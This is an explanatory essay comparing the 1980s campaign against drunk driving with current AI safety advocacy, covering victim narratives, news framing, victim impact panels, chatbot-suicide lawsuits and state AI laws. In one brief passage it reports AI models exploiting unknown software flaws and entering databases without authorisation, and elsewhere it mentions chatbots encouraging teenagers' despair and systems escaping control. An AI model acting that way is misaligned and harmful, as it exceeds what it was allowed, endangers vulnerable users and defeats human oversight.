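# How the movement against drunk driving changed norms and law, and what could carry over to AI safety

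## Drunk driving in America before and after 1980

American states outlawed drunk driving long before 1980, but until the late 1970s police, courts and much of the public treated it more as a lapse than as a serious crime. Attitudes and law then changed quickly. Bereaved parents and other citizens formed groups to press for tougher laws, most famously Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* (Lerner, 2019) counts more than 700 new state laws by the mid-1980s. Deaths also fell, though it is harder to establish how much of the fall the movement caused. People who want stronger safeguards on artificial intelligence now see the movement as a possible model.

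### Measuring drunkenness

A blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.08 means 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. A 180-pound man would need about 11 one-ounce whiskeys after a meal to reach 0.15, according to *Alcohol Safety Countermeasures Program* (1970), a planning document from the National Highway Safety Bureau, then the federal road-safety agency. Social drinkers typically stayed at 0.07 or below.

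Before chemical tests existed, courts had to infer drunkenness from signs such as slurred speech or a staggering walk, and even physicians disagreed about who was drunk. Test results were at first only evidence of intoxication. Under the federal standard of the 1960s, a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.10 was grounds for presuming a driver intoxicated, but the defendant could still dispute it. Under a per se law, driving at or above the stated BAC is itself the offence, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove impairment. Conviction is then almost certain unless the defence can discredit the measurement, according to Science Serving Society, a traffic-safety research site. Britain passed the first such law outside the Nordic countries in 1967. American limits fell in steps, from as high as 0.15 in some states to 0.10 and then 0.08. According to *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), the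 annual fact sheet of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the limit is now 0.08 in every state except Utah, which moved to 0.05 at the end of 2018.

### Two ways of counting the dead

Official statistics use two definitions, which writers often confuse. Congressional Digest's *Traffic Safety Statistics* (1998) defines the older count, *alcohol-related deaths*, as deaths in crashes where a driver, or someone outside the vehicles such as a pedestrian, had a BAC of 0.01 or more. This includes crashes where a sober driver killed a pedestrian who had been drinking. The current count, *alcohol-impaired-driving deaths*, covers only crashes where at least one driver had a BAC of 0.08 or more.

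For 1982, Infoplease's *U.S. Driving Fatalities, Total and Alcohol-Related* gives the broader count as 26,173, while *Alcohol-Impaired Driving Fatalities 1982-2014* (2015), a chart by the industry-funded group Responsibility.org using NHTSA data, gives the narrower one as 21,113. A comparison that starts with the first series and ends with the second therefore overstates the decline by about 5,000 deaths. Neither count establishes that alcohol caused a given crash. NHTSA also estimates BAC statistically where no test result exists, so its totals change slightly between publications. For 2021, its web overview *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* gives 13,384 deaths, while the later fact sheet gives 13,599.

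Figures from before 1982 are rougher still. Three of them circulate as the toll "around 1980", and each has a different origin.

- **25,000** comes from a federal report of 1968, which drew on studies of some two thousand dead drivers. It describes the 1960s.
- **28,000** appears in Brown and Russell, in *MADD and Traffic Safety*, MADD's own account of its first fifteen years, with no basis given. The same paper puts alcohol's share of traffic deaths in 1980 at about 59 percent, which would imply roughly 31,000.
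- **30,000** is an estimate for 1980 that Segal (1985), in *Drunk Driving and the National Driver Register*, worked out for Congress. NHTSA had estimated that 46 percent of fatal accidents involved a driver at 0.10 or above and another 11 percent a driver with some lower reading. Segal applied the combined 57 percent to the year's 52,600 traffic deaths. That step takes a share of crashes for a share of deaths, which is exact only if crashes with and without alcohol kill the same number of people on average.

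Lerner says drunk-driving deaths fell from 25,000 to 17,000 by 1985. But the official count of alcohol-related deaths for 1985 was 23,167, and it did not fall to about 17,300 until 1994.

### The hazard before the movement

Lerner writes that before the Second World War, most public drinking took place in city bars, and customers could take public transport home. In the suburbs of the 1950s, people who went out drinking had to travel home by car. Brewers promoted heavy drinking as part of the good life; Schaefer advertised its product as the beer to have "when you're having more than one". For young men, who made up most offenders, driving home drunk was almost a rite of passage.

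The law did little to stop drunk driving. NHTSA's *Summary of National Alcohol Safety Action Projects* estimated that the average traffic officer made two drunk-driving arrests a year, and that one in every 1,000 to 2,000 drunken trips led to an arrest. Each arrest required a great deal of paperwork. Jurors often identified with the defendant, an attitude the agency paraphrased as "There but for the grace of God go I". Drivers who had killed or maimed someone often pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour or a traffic violation.

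Brown and Russell describe the usual court response before 1980 as diversion, which meant sending the offender to a class or a treatment programme instead of imposing a criminal penalty. The theory was that drunk driving was a symptom of a drinking problem, which punishment would not fix. Bereaved families had few rights in the proceedings. Police and prosecutors called the deaths "accidents" and said the victims had been in the wrong place at the wrong time.

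All of this happened even though information about the problem was available. Congress ordered a study of alcohol and road safety in 1966, which led to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *1968 alcohol and highway safety report* (1968). The report attributed about 25,000 deaths and 800,000 crashes a year to drinking by drivers and pedestrians. Lerner credits it to A. Benjamin Kelley and William Haddon, a physician and epidemiologist who directed the National Highway Safety Bureau. AA Grapevine's *Highway Drunks Rate as Number 1 Problem* (1968) quotes Haddon calling drunken drivers "the number one problem on our highways".

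The best evidence came from a comparison the Bureau laid out in 1970. Researchers stopped drivers at the times and places where fatal crashes had happened and asked them to take a voluntary breath test. About 2 percent had a blood alcohol level above 0.10, compared with 12 percent of drivers who had died in crashes judged not to be their fault and 53 percent of those judged to be at fault. Drunk drivers had reason to refuse the test, and a high reading may have influenced the judgement of who was at fault, but these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2 and 53 percent.

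Based on the high readings among the dead, the Bureau blamed about two-thirds of the deaths on "problem drinkers", some 7 percent of drivers. That conclusion shaped policy for a decade. The planners were open about their political reasons for focusing on this group. About three-quarters of drivers drank, so a general campaign against drinking and driving seemed to accuse most of the electorate and won little support. The planners assumed that a programme aimed at a deviant minority would win more.

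### The Alcohol Safety Action Projects

They designed the Alcohol Safety Action Projects, which NHTSA, the Bureau's successor, ran in 35 communities during the 1970s. NHTSA put the cost at $88 million; Segal gives $78 million. Each project had an office to coordinate police, courts, treatment agencies and publicity. Extra patrols and faster court procedures were meant to deter social drinkers by making arrest more likely, while screening after arrest was meant to identify problem drinkers and send them to treatment.

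Police at most sites doubled or tripled their drunk-driving arrests, and the projects referred about a quarter of a million drivers to classes or treatment. Social drinkers who attended classes had better driving records afterwards than those who only paid a fine. Short treatment programmes did much less for problem drinkers, the group the projects had targeted. NHTSA compared night-time fatal crashes in the 35 communities with those in 25 similar communities without a project. Crashes showed a statistically significant fall in 12 of the 35 and in none of the 25. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, but the other 23 sites had no detectable gain, and the agency was assessing its own programme.

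Brown and Russell hold that a lack of citizen support and press coverage limited the projects, but NHTSA reported that local publicity had raised public awareness and support. Brown was MADD's national president and had an interest in showing that little happened before citizens got involved, so the claim should be discounted somewhat. Still, both accounts can be right, because residents may tell a survey they approve of a project without turning up to defend its budget. When the temporary federal grants ran out, Segal notes, state and local governments took over some of the projects and dropped others.

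### The main dates

- **1978:** The journalist Doris Aiken founded Remove Intoxicated Drivers (RID) after a drunk driver killed two teenagers in upstate New York.
- **1980:** Candy Lightner founded MADD in California, after a driver with previous drunk-driving convictions killed Lightner's 13-year-old daughter.
- **1981:** Students Against Driving Drunk (SADD) began work in high schools.
- **1982:** President Reagan set up a commission on drunk driving in April, after more than 300 members of Congress had asked for one.
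- **1984:** Reagan signed a law in July that put pressure on states, through their highway money, to raise the drinking age to 21.
- **2000:** Congress used highway money again, this time to make 0.08 the limit nationwide. Every state had adopted it by 2004.
- **2021:** Congress directed NHTSA to require technology in new cars that prevents drunk driving.

### Deaths since 1982

On the narrower count, deaths fell by 53 percent between 1982 and 2011. Then the decline stopped. Deaths stayed between about 10,000 and 11,000 a year for most of the 2010s, jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic and have come only part of the way back. The NHTSA fact sheet gives these figures:

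| Year | Alcohol-impaired-driving deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10,196 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 11,727 | 0.40 |
| 2021 | 13,599 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | 13,458 | 0.42 |
| 2023 | 12,382 | 0.38 |
| 2024 | 11,904 | 0.36 |

Drunk driving deaths fell in 2024 for the third year in a row but were still 17 percent above their 2019 level, according to MADD's *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024*. The National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* shows that the share of traffic deaths involving a drunk driver has dropped from 48 percent in 1982 to 30 percent.

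Drunk drivers themselves made up 61 percent of the people killed in drunk-driving crashes in 2024, and their passengers made up another 12 percent. People in other vehicles or on foot, the victims most likely to appear in a campaign, were about a quarter. In 68 percent of the deaths, a driver in the crash had a BAC of at least 0.15, nearly twice the legal limit. Haddon's bureau was looking at much the same kind of heavy drinker in the 1960s.

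### Why AI safety advocates cite the case

This history appeals to people who worry about AI. Federal experts documented the lethal danger of drunk driving in 1968, but only a modest programme followed. Ten years later people without technical credentials began to organise, and by the end of 1984 Congress had acted twice. Much work on AI safety, meaning the laws, company practices and technical safeguards that might prevent serious harm from AI systems, has so far resembled the expert phase, with research, advice to officials and cooperation with companies. Advocates of public campaigning, some of whom want to halt the most advanced development, argue that this approach leaves politicians without voter support against industry lobbying. They also argue that public pressure would shift the burden of proof, so that developers had to show their systems were safe. They concede that a mass campaign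 could make AI a partisan issue.

Drunk driving was killing more than 20,000 Americans a year when the movement against it began, so it is a closer precedent for *present AI harms* than for *catastrophic AI risk*. Present AI harms are injuries to identifiable people that someone has already attributed to an AI system. Built In, a technology trade publication, cites teenagers who killed themselves after talking to a chatbot and wrongful arrests that followed biased facial recognition. Catastrophic AI risk is the prospect of mass death or loss of human control from advanced AI. It has not happened, so no parent can yet testify to having lost a child to it.

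The two overlap more than the definitions suggest. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorisation. These incidents have already happened, and they are also evidence about worse ones to come. State legislators have been working on both kinds of problem. According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026), some bills deal with how chatbots treat children and others with preventing an AI-caused catastrophe.

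In late 2026 the main legal duties aimed at catastrophic risk came from the states, because Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework as of September (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who are whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). It lets the companies design their own risk controls. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law's threshold for "catastrophic risk" is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, which is much lower than loss of human control. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, and AI Law Tracker lists New York's as taking effect on 1 January 2027. Two drafts in Congress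 could override all three laws, though neither had been enacted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published in September, describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

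## How victims' stories turned accidents into crimes

The federal experts published the death toll in 1968, and little changed. The movement of the 1980s relied on the *victim narrative*, in which a victim or bereaved relative tells their own story to win attention or change the law. Parents spoke in public about their dead children, and newspapers and television covered the children by name. Campaigners insisted that these deaths were violent crimes, not accidents. Legislators who wanted to vote against the campaigners had to do so in front of the parents.

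### From a speech to a change in the law

Candy Lightner gave her first public speech at a traffic safety conference in 1980. She described a freckle-faced 13-year-old whom a drunk driver with several previous convictions had recently killed, then ended by saying, "That girl was my daughter." Reporters ran out of the auditorium to call their photographers, according to *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*. Specialists would have learned little from the talk, since repeat offenders had been killing children for decades, but it gave the press a victim's mother to photograph, which fatality statistics could not.

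Lightner set up MADD in Sacramento, California's capital, about four months after her daughter's death. Her first request was for a state task force on drunk driving. According to the Communication Initiative's *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem*, a summary of a 1988 article by the sociologist Craig Reinarman, politicians found this easy to grant because the issue seemed minor and nobody was likely to oppose a task force. She became a regular visitor to the offices of Governor Jerry Brown and of legislators, where she also demanded stricter laws, and she appeared on *60 Minutes* and *The Phil Donahue Show*. Lerner describes her as a compelling guest who could deliver a sound bite, debate opponents and seemingly cry at will.

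Cindi Lamb campaigned in Maryland after a driver who had drunk two pints of whiskey for breakfast left her five-month-old daughter paralysed. *Collective Action and News Report Framing* (Low, 2004), a doctoral study of press coverage, reproduces part of an April 1982 *Washington Post* report on a state legislature's new drunk-driving laws. The passage doesn't name the state, but the details fit Maryland. The reporter called MADD "a loosely organized but highly effective group" of victims' relatives and credited it with exploiting lawmakers' nervousness in an election year. The legislators raised the drinking age for beer and light wine from 18 to 21, allowed the confiscation of repeat offenders' licence plates for 120 days, and required blood-alcohol tests of drivers in fatal crashes. This is one journalist's judgement of why the bills passed, but the journalist was writing at the time and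 close to the events.

Activists redefined the deaths by stressing the driver's choices. MADD argued in a pamphlet that nobody should call a drunk-driving crash an accident, because it follows from two decisions, to drink and then to drive. Activists went further and called offenders murderers. The political climate helped them, since politicians of either party could support the cause. Lerner points out that it drew on the protest movements of the left, including feminism, and also suited Reagan-era conservatives, who were declaring wars on crime and drugs and taking up the rights of crime victims.

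Opposing the movement became awkward. When the Senate voted on the drinking age in June 1984, a CBS correspondent told viewers that senators could feel the pressure just by looking up at the gallery, where MADD and its allies were sitting. A courthouse reporter whom Low interviewed had heard that in the 1960s and 1970s the police routinely stopped the local prosecutor for driving drunk and took the prosecutor home. By the time the reporter covered the court, the same stop would have ended the prosecutor's career, probably before any verdict.

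### Episodes and trends

A *frame* is the way a problem is presented, which suggests who is to blame and what should be done. Researchers on news coverage call a frame *episodic* if it presents a single event or person, such as one crash and the family it bereaved, and *thematic* if it presents trends, causes and policies, such as the yearly toll or a comparison of state laws. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found in 1990 that stories about individual poor people led audiences to blame individuals for poverty, while stories about general conditions led them to blame society.

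The same logic ought to apply to drunk driving. The National Academies' *Content Analysis of Alcohol-Impaired Driving Stories in the News* (2018) examined 147 stories that ran in American newspapers and on cable channels between 2010 and 2017. About 45 percent covered only a specific incident, and the rest discussed the wider problem, with or without one. Half of the stories treated drunk driving as a matter of individual responsibility. One person coded the whole sample, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

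This is a problem for any campaign like MADD's. Tragedies got MADD into the news, but Iyengar's result implies that audiences would then want the culprit punished and nothing more. MADD wanted new laws, so it needed journalists to include its legislative demands in their stories about the tragedies. Low's study gives some idea of how often they did.

### What journalists adopted and what they ignored

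Walter Low, who had covered a drunk-driving trial as a television photojournalist, analysed 900 articles from the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* and 138 reports from the three main television networks. He compared coverage from 1969–1980 with coverage from 1981–1990, which he treated as the MADD era.

The volume of coverage changed most. In a sample of newspaper articles from 1975 onwards, the average number per two-year period rose from about 22 before 1981 to about 136 afterwards, with a peak of 197 in 1983–84. Newspapers also reported MADD's demands more often. The share of articles that mentioned at least one of the movement's goals, such as a higher drinking age or longer jail terms, rose from 20 percent to either 47 or 53 percent (the counts and percentages in Low's table conflict). On television the share rose from 26 to 60 percent. The proportion of newspaper articles mainly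 about police and crime fell from 58 to 42 percent, because journalists were writing more about legislation and campaigning. So stories about tragedies did not crowd out policy, although a strict reading of the framing research might suggest that they would.

The movement changed moral judgement and penalties more than it changed language. As Low concludes, MADD failed to change reporters' wording. Use of "accident" in the two newspapers hardly changed, while phrases such as "drunk driving accident" rose from 13 to 29 percent of network reports. Half of the eight reporters Low interviewed said "accident" without prompting. Yet in February 1990 NBC reported a 16-year sentence for Larry Mahoney, whom a jury had convicted of killing 27 people in what the newsreader called the nation's worst drunk driving "accident". Evidently people could keep the old word and still regard the driver as a criminal.

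MADD had no more success with statistics. It wanted reporters to say that about half of all traffic deaths involved alcohol, but the share of newspaper articles that gave such a figure fell from 15 percent to 6 percent.

The interviews help to explain this pattern, though 11 of the 19 reporters Low contacted declined to take part, mostly because they remembered too little. Those who did talk said MADD was a useful source because it tracked cases through busy courthouses, pointed out ones they had missed and could put them in touch with a bereaved family. One described the ideal MADD story as an honours student who dies on the eve of graduation. Another said, "It's hard to sell a story unless you have some real people," but also recalled complaints from poorer and minority readers that a white teenager's death made the front of the local section while shootings of their own children went unmentioned.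 This kind of coverage favours victims whom readers find blameless and promising. Stories about drunk drivers and their passengers, who make up most of the dead, were even harder to sell.

None of this proves that MADD caused the surge in coverage. Low compares two periods, and much else changed between them. New laws also generated news, because a fatal drunk-driving case that could become a felony trial produced more hearings for reporters to attend. One of Low's interviewees thought that attitudes had begun to shift before MADD existed and that Lightner "crystallized" a feeling people already had.

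### An experiment on naming the cause

*Increasing Support for Alcohol-Control Enforcement Through News Coverage* (Slater, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which adults read news stories about violent crimes, car crashes and other injuries. There were 789 participants, according to HealthDay's *Support for Tougher Liquor Laws Rises When Booze, Crime Linked*. The experiment varied whether a story mentioned alcohol as a cause, which separated the effect of the story from other influences. Readers whose stories mentioned alcohol were more willing to support enforcement of alcohol-control laws, which include rules against underage drinking and against serving customers who are already drunk.

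Each story described a single incident, yet the stories raised support for controls on alcohol sales, which go well beyond punishing one offender. This complicates the view that such stories only lead readers to blame individuals. If a story identifies a cause that the law can act on, readers seem able to connect it to policy themselves.

Newspapers seldom mention alcohol when they report crimes and injuries. Ohio State University's *News articles linking alcohol to crimes or accidents increase support* reports an earlier count by Slater's team, which found that newspapers mentioned alcohol in only 7.3 percent of articles on violent crime and 4.8 percent of those on accidental injuries. Slater acknowledged that the effect of a single article might fade quickly, but argued that repetition in local news would renew it. His participants gave opinions immediately after reading, which is different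 from voting or lobbying, although Itzhak Yanovitzky's study of coverage from 1978 to 1995 did find a link between news attention and policy action. The experiment also tested the mention of alcohol without a grieving parent, so it supports only one part of the mechanism and can't show how much Lightner's tears added.

### Reinarman's objection

Craig Reinarman accepted that MADD was effective but objected to what its success left out. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of his article, MADD cast drunk drivers as "violent killers" and so made the problem one of personal morality. This fitted the Reagan years, when Nancy Reagan's "Just say no" campaign treated drugs the same way. It also suited business. Television networks could run MADD's stories without risking their alcohol advertising income, and alcohol producers came to support Lightner's work.

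Reinarman contrasted MADD with the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that attacked the alcohol industry's huge advertising campaigns at about the same time. CSPI argued in policy terms and named corporations as the problem. It had no equivalent of a mother holding a photograph, and it threatened the revenue of the media it needed.

A defender of MADD could reply that the narrow target won allies whom a campaign against drinking would have lost, including legislators, broadcasters and the many voters who drank. Federal planners had chosen to focus on problem drinkers in 1970 for the same reason. MADD's agenda also grew broader than its rhetoric. The movement's goals included a drinking age of 21, lower blood-alcohol limits and legal liability for people who serve drunk customers. The first two restrict people who have harmed nobody, and Lerner notes that the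 beverage industry fought both vehemently, which suggests that the movement did not spare the industry.

The summary also goes too far in repeating the claim that hardly anyone had identified drunk driving as a major problem before MADD. The federal Alcohol Safety Action Projects had already targeted it in the 1970s. But Reinarman was right about advertising. A story about a killer who chose to drink and drive has no obvious place for the brewer who told customers to have more than one. The narrow frame helped the movement pass laws about drivers, and eventually about young drinkers, but gave it little to use against alcohol marketing.

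### When the audience is the offender

MADD also used victims' stories on offenders. At a *victim impact panel*, a few people injured or bereaved by drunk drivers describe their suffering to convicted drivers ordered by a court to attend. According to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Victim Impact Panels* (2023), a review of the research, a judge and a couple named Larry and Shirley Anderson started the panels in 1984, and MADD adopted them in 1989. The idea was that fines left offenders feeling unlucky or persecuted, while hearing a parent's grief would make them feel empathy, which would change how they behaved.

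In surveys after the panels, offenders report more empathy and promise not to drink and drive again. Findings on whether they keep that promise depend heavily on how researchers chose the comparison group.

| Place | How the comparison worked | Offenders | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | Random assignment | 833 | No reduction over two years; odds of two or more new arrests twice as high with a panel |
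| San Juan County, New Mexico | Random assignment | 99 | No significant difference |
| California and Oregon | Matching by age and sex | 2,092 | No lasting effect, except possibly among Oregon drivers over 35 |
| Clarke County, Georgia | Offenders of 1994 against those of 1993 | 834 | 15.8 percent rearrested with a panel, 33.5 percent without, over five years |
| North Dakota | One judge's cases against those of other judges | 783 | Odds of a new conviction 1.8 times as high without a panel, over eight years |

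Woodall, Delaney and colleagues ran the largest randomized trial, reported in *A Randomized Trial of Victim Impact Panels’ DWI Deterrence Effectiveness*. They assigned 407 convicted drivers to the state's standard six-session course and 426 to the same course plus a panel. Immediately afterwards, the panel group reported fewer days of drinking and driving, but a year later that difference had gone. After two years the panel group had slightly more arrests on average, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Among drivers with earlier offences, those who attended a panel had since received more traffic convictions. The team suspected that repeat offenders felt confronted, which in studies of alcohol treatment tends to lead to more drinking. They examined many outcomes, so the evidence that panels did harm is weaker than the evidence that they didn't help. The Washington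 review also lists a trial of 813 drivers in the same county that found no effect on reoffending, but this looks like the same experiment and shouldn't be counted twice.

The San Juan trial took place in a 28-day jail programme. It compared 56 offenders who attended a panel with 43 who did not, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database. A study that small could easily miss a modest benefit.

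The two favourable results come from studies with obvious weaknesses. In Georgia, the panel group and the comparison group came from different years, so anything else that changed between 1993 and 1994 could have affected the rates. The North Dakota study, *Do Victim Impact Panels Have Sustained Effects on DUI Recidivism?* (2022), has a more ingenious design. It uses the fact that one judge out of nine thought the panels useless and never ordered them. Clerks assigned cases to judges in rotation, which should have produced similar groups, but the sceptical judge's offenders were 12 percentage points more likely to have an earlier drunk-driving conviction. The study adjusted for this statistically. However, its panel group came from a register of people who had turned up and paid the $50 fee, while its comparison group included everyone the sceptical judge had sentenced. People who comply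 with a court order are probably less likely to reoffend anyway.

The randomized trials deserve more weight, and based on them, courts have no good reason to expect panels to reduce drunk driving. A plausible explanation for why the same stories work on a legislature is that a legislator has to act once, in public, while the story is still fresh. An offender has to make the right choice on every night out for years, often with a drinking problem and sometimes already drunk.

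### Families and chatbots

Megan Garcia is the closest counterpart to Lightner in AI. Her 14-year-old son took his own life in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia sued Character.AI and Google, and the companies later settled. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) calls her suit the first American lawsuit against an AI chatbot company. *Protect what's human* (Combs) reports that Garcia also testified before Congress and had an audience with Pope Leo XIV.

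Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025 after using OpenAI's ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI that August, and in September Matthew testified at the same Senate hearing as Garcia. Other families have kept coming forward. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) features Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

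Civil lawsuits draw press attention to these families' stories much as criminal trials did for MADD's families, by giving reporters hearings to attend and documents to quote. Mathias's father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Such transcripts are vivid evidence, but they don't settle a case the way a blood-alcohol reading over the limit does. A court still has to decide how much the chatbot contributed to a suicide and whether product-liability law applies.

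Changes followed quickly. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. California passed its first law on companion chatbots in October 2025 and a much stricter one, SB 1119, in September 2026. According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), SB 1119 carries Adam Raine's name, limits how long minors may talk to chatbots, and requires safety plans and built-in mental-health resources. Operators must also alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and companies that fail to act can face legal liability. A photograph with the Associated Press's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine at the signing event, seated between two members of the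 state assembly and holding a picture of her son.

Judging by that photograph, the families did make a difference, most clearly to what the law covers. A duty to alert parents about self-harm responds directly to deaths like Adam's, and a legislator worried about AI in general would not think of that provision first.

Whether California would have regulated chatbots without the victims' stories is much less certain. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on the same day as 12 other child-protection bills, one of which restricts "addictive" social media for under-16s. Legislators already had a model to copy. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states by August 2026 and complains that many of them transfer ideas from social media. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and Bernard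 and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of their claims echo those against Meta, which had settled in August. Bereaved parents had a part in the social-media fight too, so the stories may have worked partly through that older campaign. But the sequence of death, lawsuit and statute doesn't show how much each cause mattered, and there is no comparison state that differed only in the testimony.

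Industry support makes the record even harder to interpret. OpenAI backed SB 1119, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools." McQue reports that technology companies, including Google, were helping to write state chatbot safety rules while trying to exempt some of their key products. A company may support a bill because public grief has made opposing it too damaging, which would be Lightner's mechanism. It may also do so because the bill is cheap to comply with, or because helping to draft it is the best way to weaken it, and it could easily have several of these motives at once.

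Reinarman's objection applies here in a changed form, because MADD blamed the individual and mostly left the producer alone, whereas Garcia and the Raines blame the producer. One obvious response for critics is to shift responsibility back to the household. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides show a clear need for regulation, but argues that solutions to many of the problems should start with parents, and recommends better parental controls over the kind of time limits that California adopted. Newsom took the other side at the signing: "Parents can't compete. Can't compete with the engineering." A drunk driver's guilt was plain enough that nobody had to win this argument before passing a law, but it makes up most of the debate over chatbots.

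### From child protection to catastrophic risk

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", is trying to connect these stories to a wider cause. In late 2025 it gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass human abilities. In February 2026 it launched its Protect What's Human advertising campaign. Hardin, writing for FLI, says the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Garcia endorsed the campaign and warned in its launch statement that AI had "invaded our homes and children's lives".

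The advertisements stay close to everyday life. Combs describes one about whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and another in praise of the hands that built America. FLI uses them to ask viewers to support regulating AI, but in Combs's description neither mentions human extinction or loss of control. FLI has evidently decided that talking about children and jobs is a better way to reach voters in Iowa. It has published no measurement of whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, including about superintelligence.

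So far, the laws that bereaved families have helped to win protect children from chatbots. Some of their requirements resemble those in laws on catastrophic risk. SB 1119 requires safety plans from chatbot operators, much as California's SB 53 requires risk assessments from developers of the most advanced models, and learning to check the safety plans may help a state check the risk assessments. But a developer could comply with every rule on session limits and parental alerts and still train a system it can't control.

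Slater's experiment gives a reason to think that support could spread further, because a story about one injury raised support for enforcing general laws on alcohol. But alcohol had contributed to that injury and was also what the laws restricted. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's despair and a future system that escapes human control are both "AI", but they fail in different ways and need different remedies. Published experiments on AI messages are a better guide here than analogy.

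A legislator who hears Garcia could still connect the harm to children with the larger dangers of AI, depending on how the companies behaved. If a company released a product to children without adequate safeguards because it was in a hurry to gain users, it is reasonable to doubt that it will be more careful with something far more dangerous. Making that argument requires evidence of what executives knew and when, which the lawsuits may produce if they reach trial. A settlement like Garcia's can keep such evidence out of court.

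## How local chapters kept up the pressure

A parent's testimony could help pass a bill, but courts heard drunk-driving cases every week, and a reluctant legislative committee could wait for reporters to lose interest. MADD therefore built local chapters, usually led by people whom drunk drivers had injured or bereaved. The chapters watched the courts, helped new victims, and were still active when the next legislative session opened.

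### What a chapter did

A chapter often began with one family. Norma Phillips, whose son died in a drunk-driving crash on Thanksgiving Day 1981, organised one in San Diego within a year, and it soon had more than 1,500 members. Micky Sadoff ran the Milwaukee chapter out of a bedroom closet while caring for her husband, who had severe head injuries. Both women later became national president of MADD, according to *Legacy of Leadership* (2005), an article in the organisation's own magazine, *Driven*.

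Brown and Russell explain that when a family asked for help, a MADD advocate helped it prepare a victim impact statement, which told the court how the crash had changed the family's life. The advocate also went to court with the family, invited it to a support group and helped it apply for state compensation. Families needed this help whether or not they ever campaigned. But it must also have brought in recruits, since a family that had sat through a lenient sentencing beside a MADD volunteer already knew what the group wanted to change.

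Chapter members also sat in courtrooms to monitor how judges handled cases. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* explains that this work revealed how often offenders escaped the harsher penalties. Judges often did not impose the full licence suspension that the law provided, even though research had found that losing a licence prevented further offences better than any other penalty. Legislators could not have learned this from the statutes alone. Activists responded by pressing for *administrative licence revocation*, which lets a state's motor-vehicle department suspend a driver's licence at the time of arrest, before any trial. Forty states eventually had such laws.

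MADD relied mostly on outside funding at first. Its largest source of seed money was NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, according to the National Academies' *Getting to Zero Alcohol-Impaired Driving Fatalities* (2018). Federal money also supported MADD's training programmes, and highway-safety officials took part in its conferences for activists. The Communication Initiative adds that Lightner sought grants early on and spent them on brochures, then hired a direct-mail firm whose mailing list was aimed at Christians. That choice fitted where the early chapters formed. A 1983 paper by the sociologists Ritchey and Daniels, cited by Brown and Russell, found that the chapters' location was related to conservative politics, religion and region. Ritchey and Daniels expected MADD to win little more than a symbolic victory.

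### Counting chapters and members

MADD grew quickly, but sources disagree about how quickly. EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)* and the encyclopedia entry *Lightner, Candy* cover the early years. The Los Angeles Times' *MADD Board Ousts Founder Candy Lightner* and an article in D Magazine, a Dallas monthly, date from around the time Lightner lost control of the organisation in 1985. The highest figures come from much later accounts, Arlington Magazine's *An Impaired Motorist, a Child Lost and a Mother’s Fight* and *Be Leaderfull*, a book chapter on leadership.

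| Date | Chapters | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1982 | About 100 | | EBSCO |
| End of 1984 | 325 | | *Lightner, Candy* |
| 1985 | 320 | | EBSCO |
| 1985 | 377 | | National Academies |
| October 1985 | 350 | | Los Angeles Times |
| Late 1985 | 367 | 600,000 | D Magazine |
| 1985 | Over 400 | 2 million | Arlington Magazine |
| About 1985 | Over 450 | 2 million, including donors | *Be Leaderfull* |

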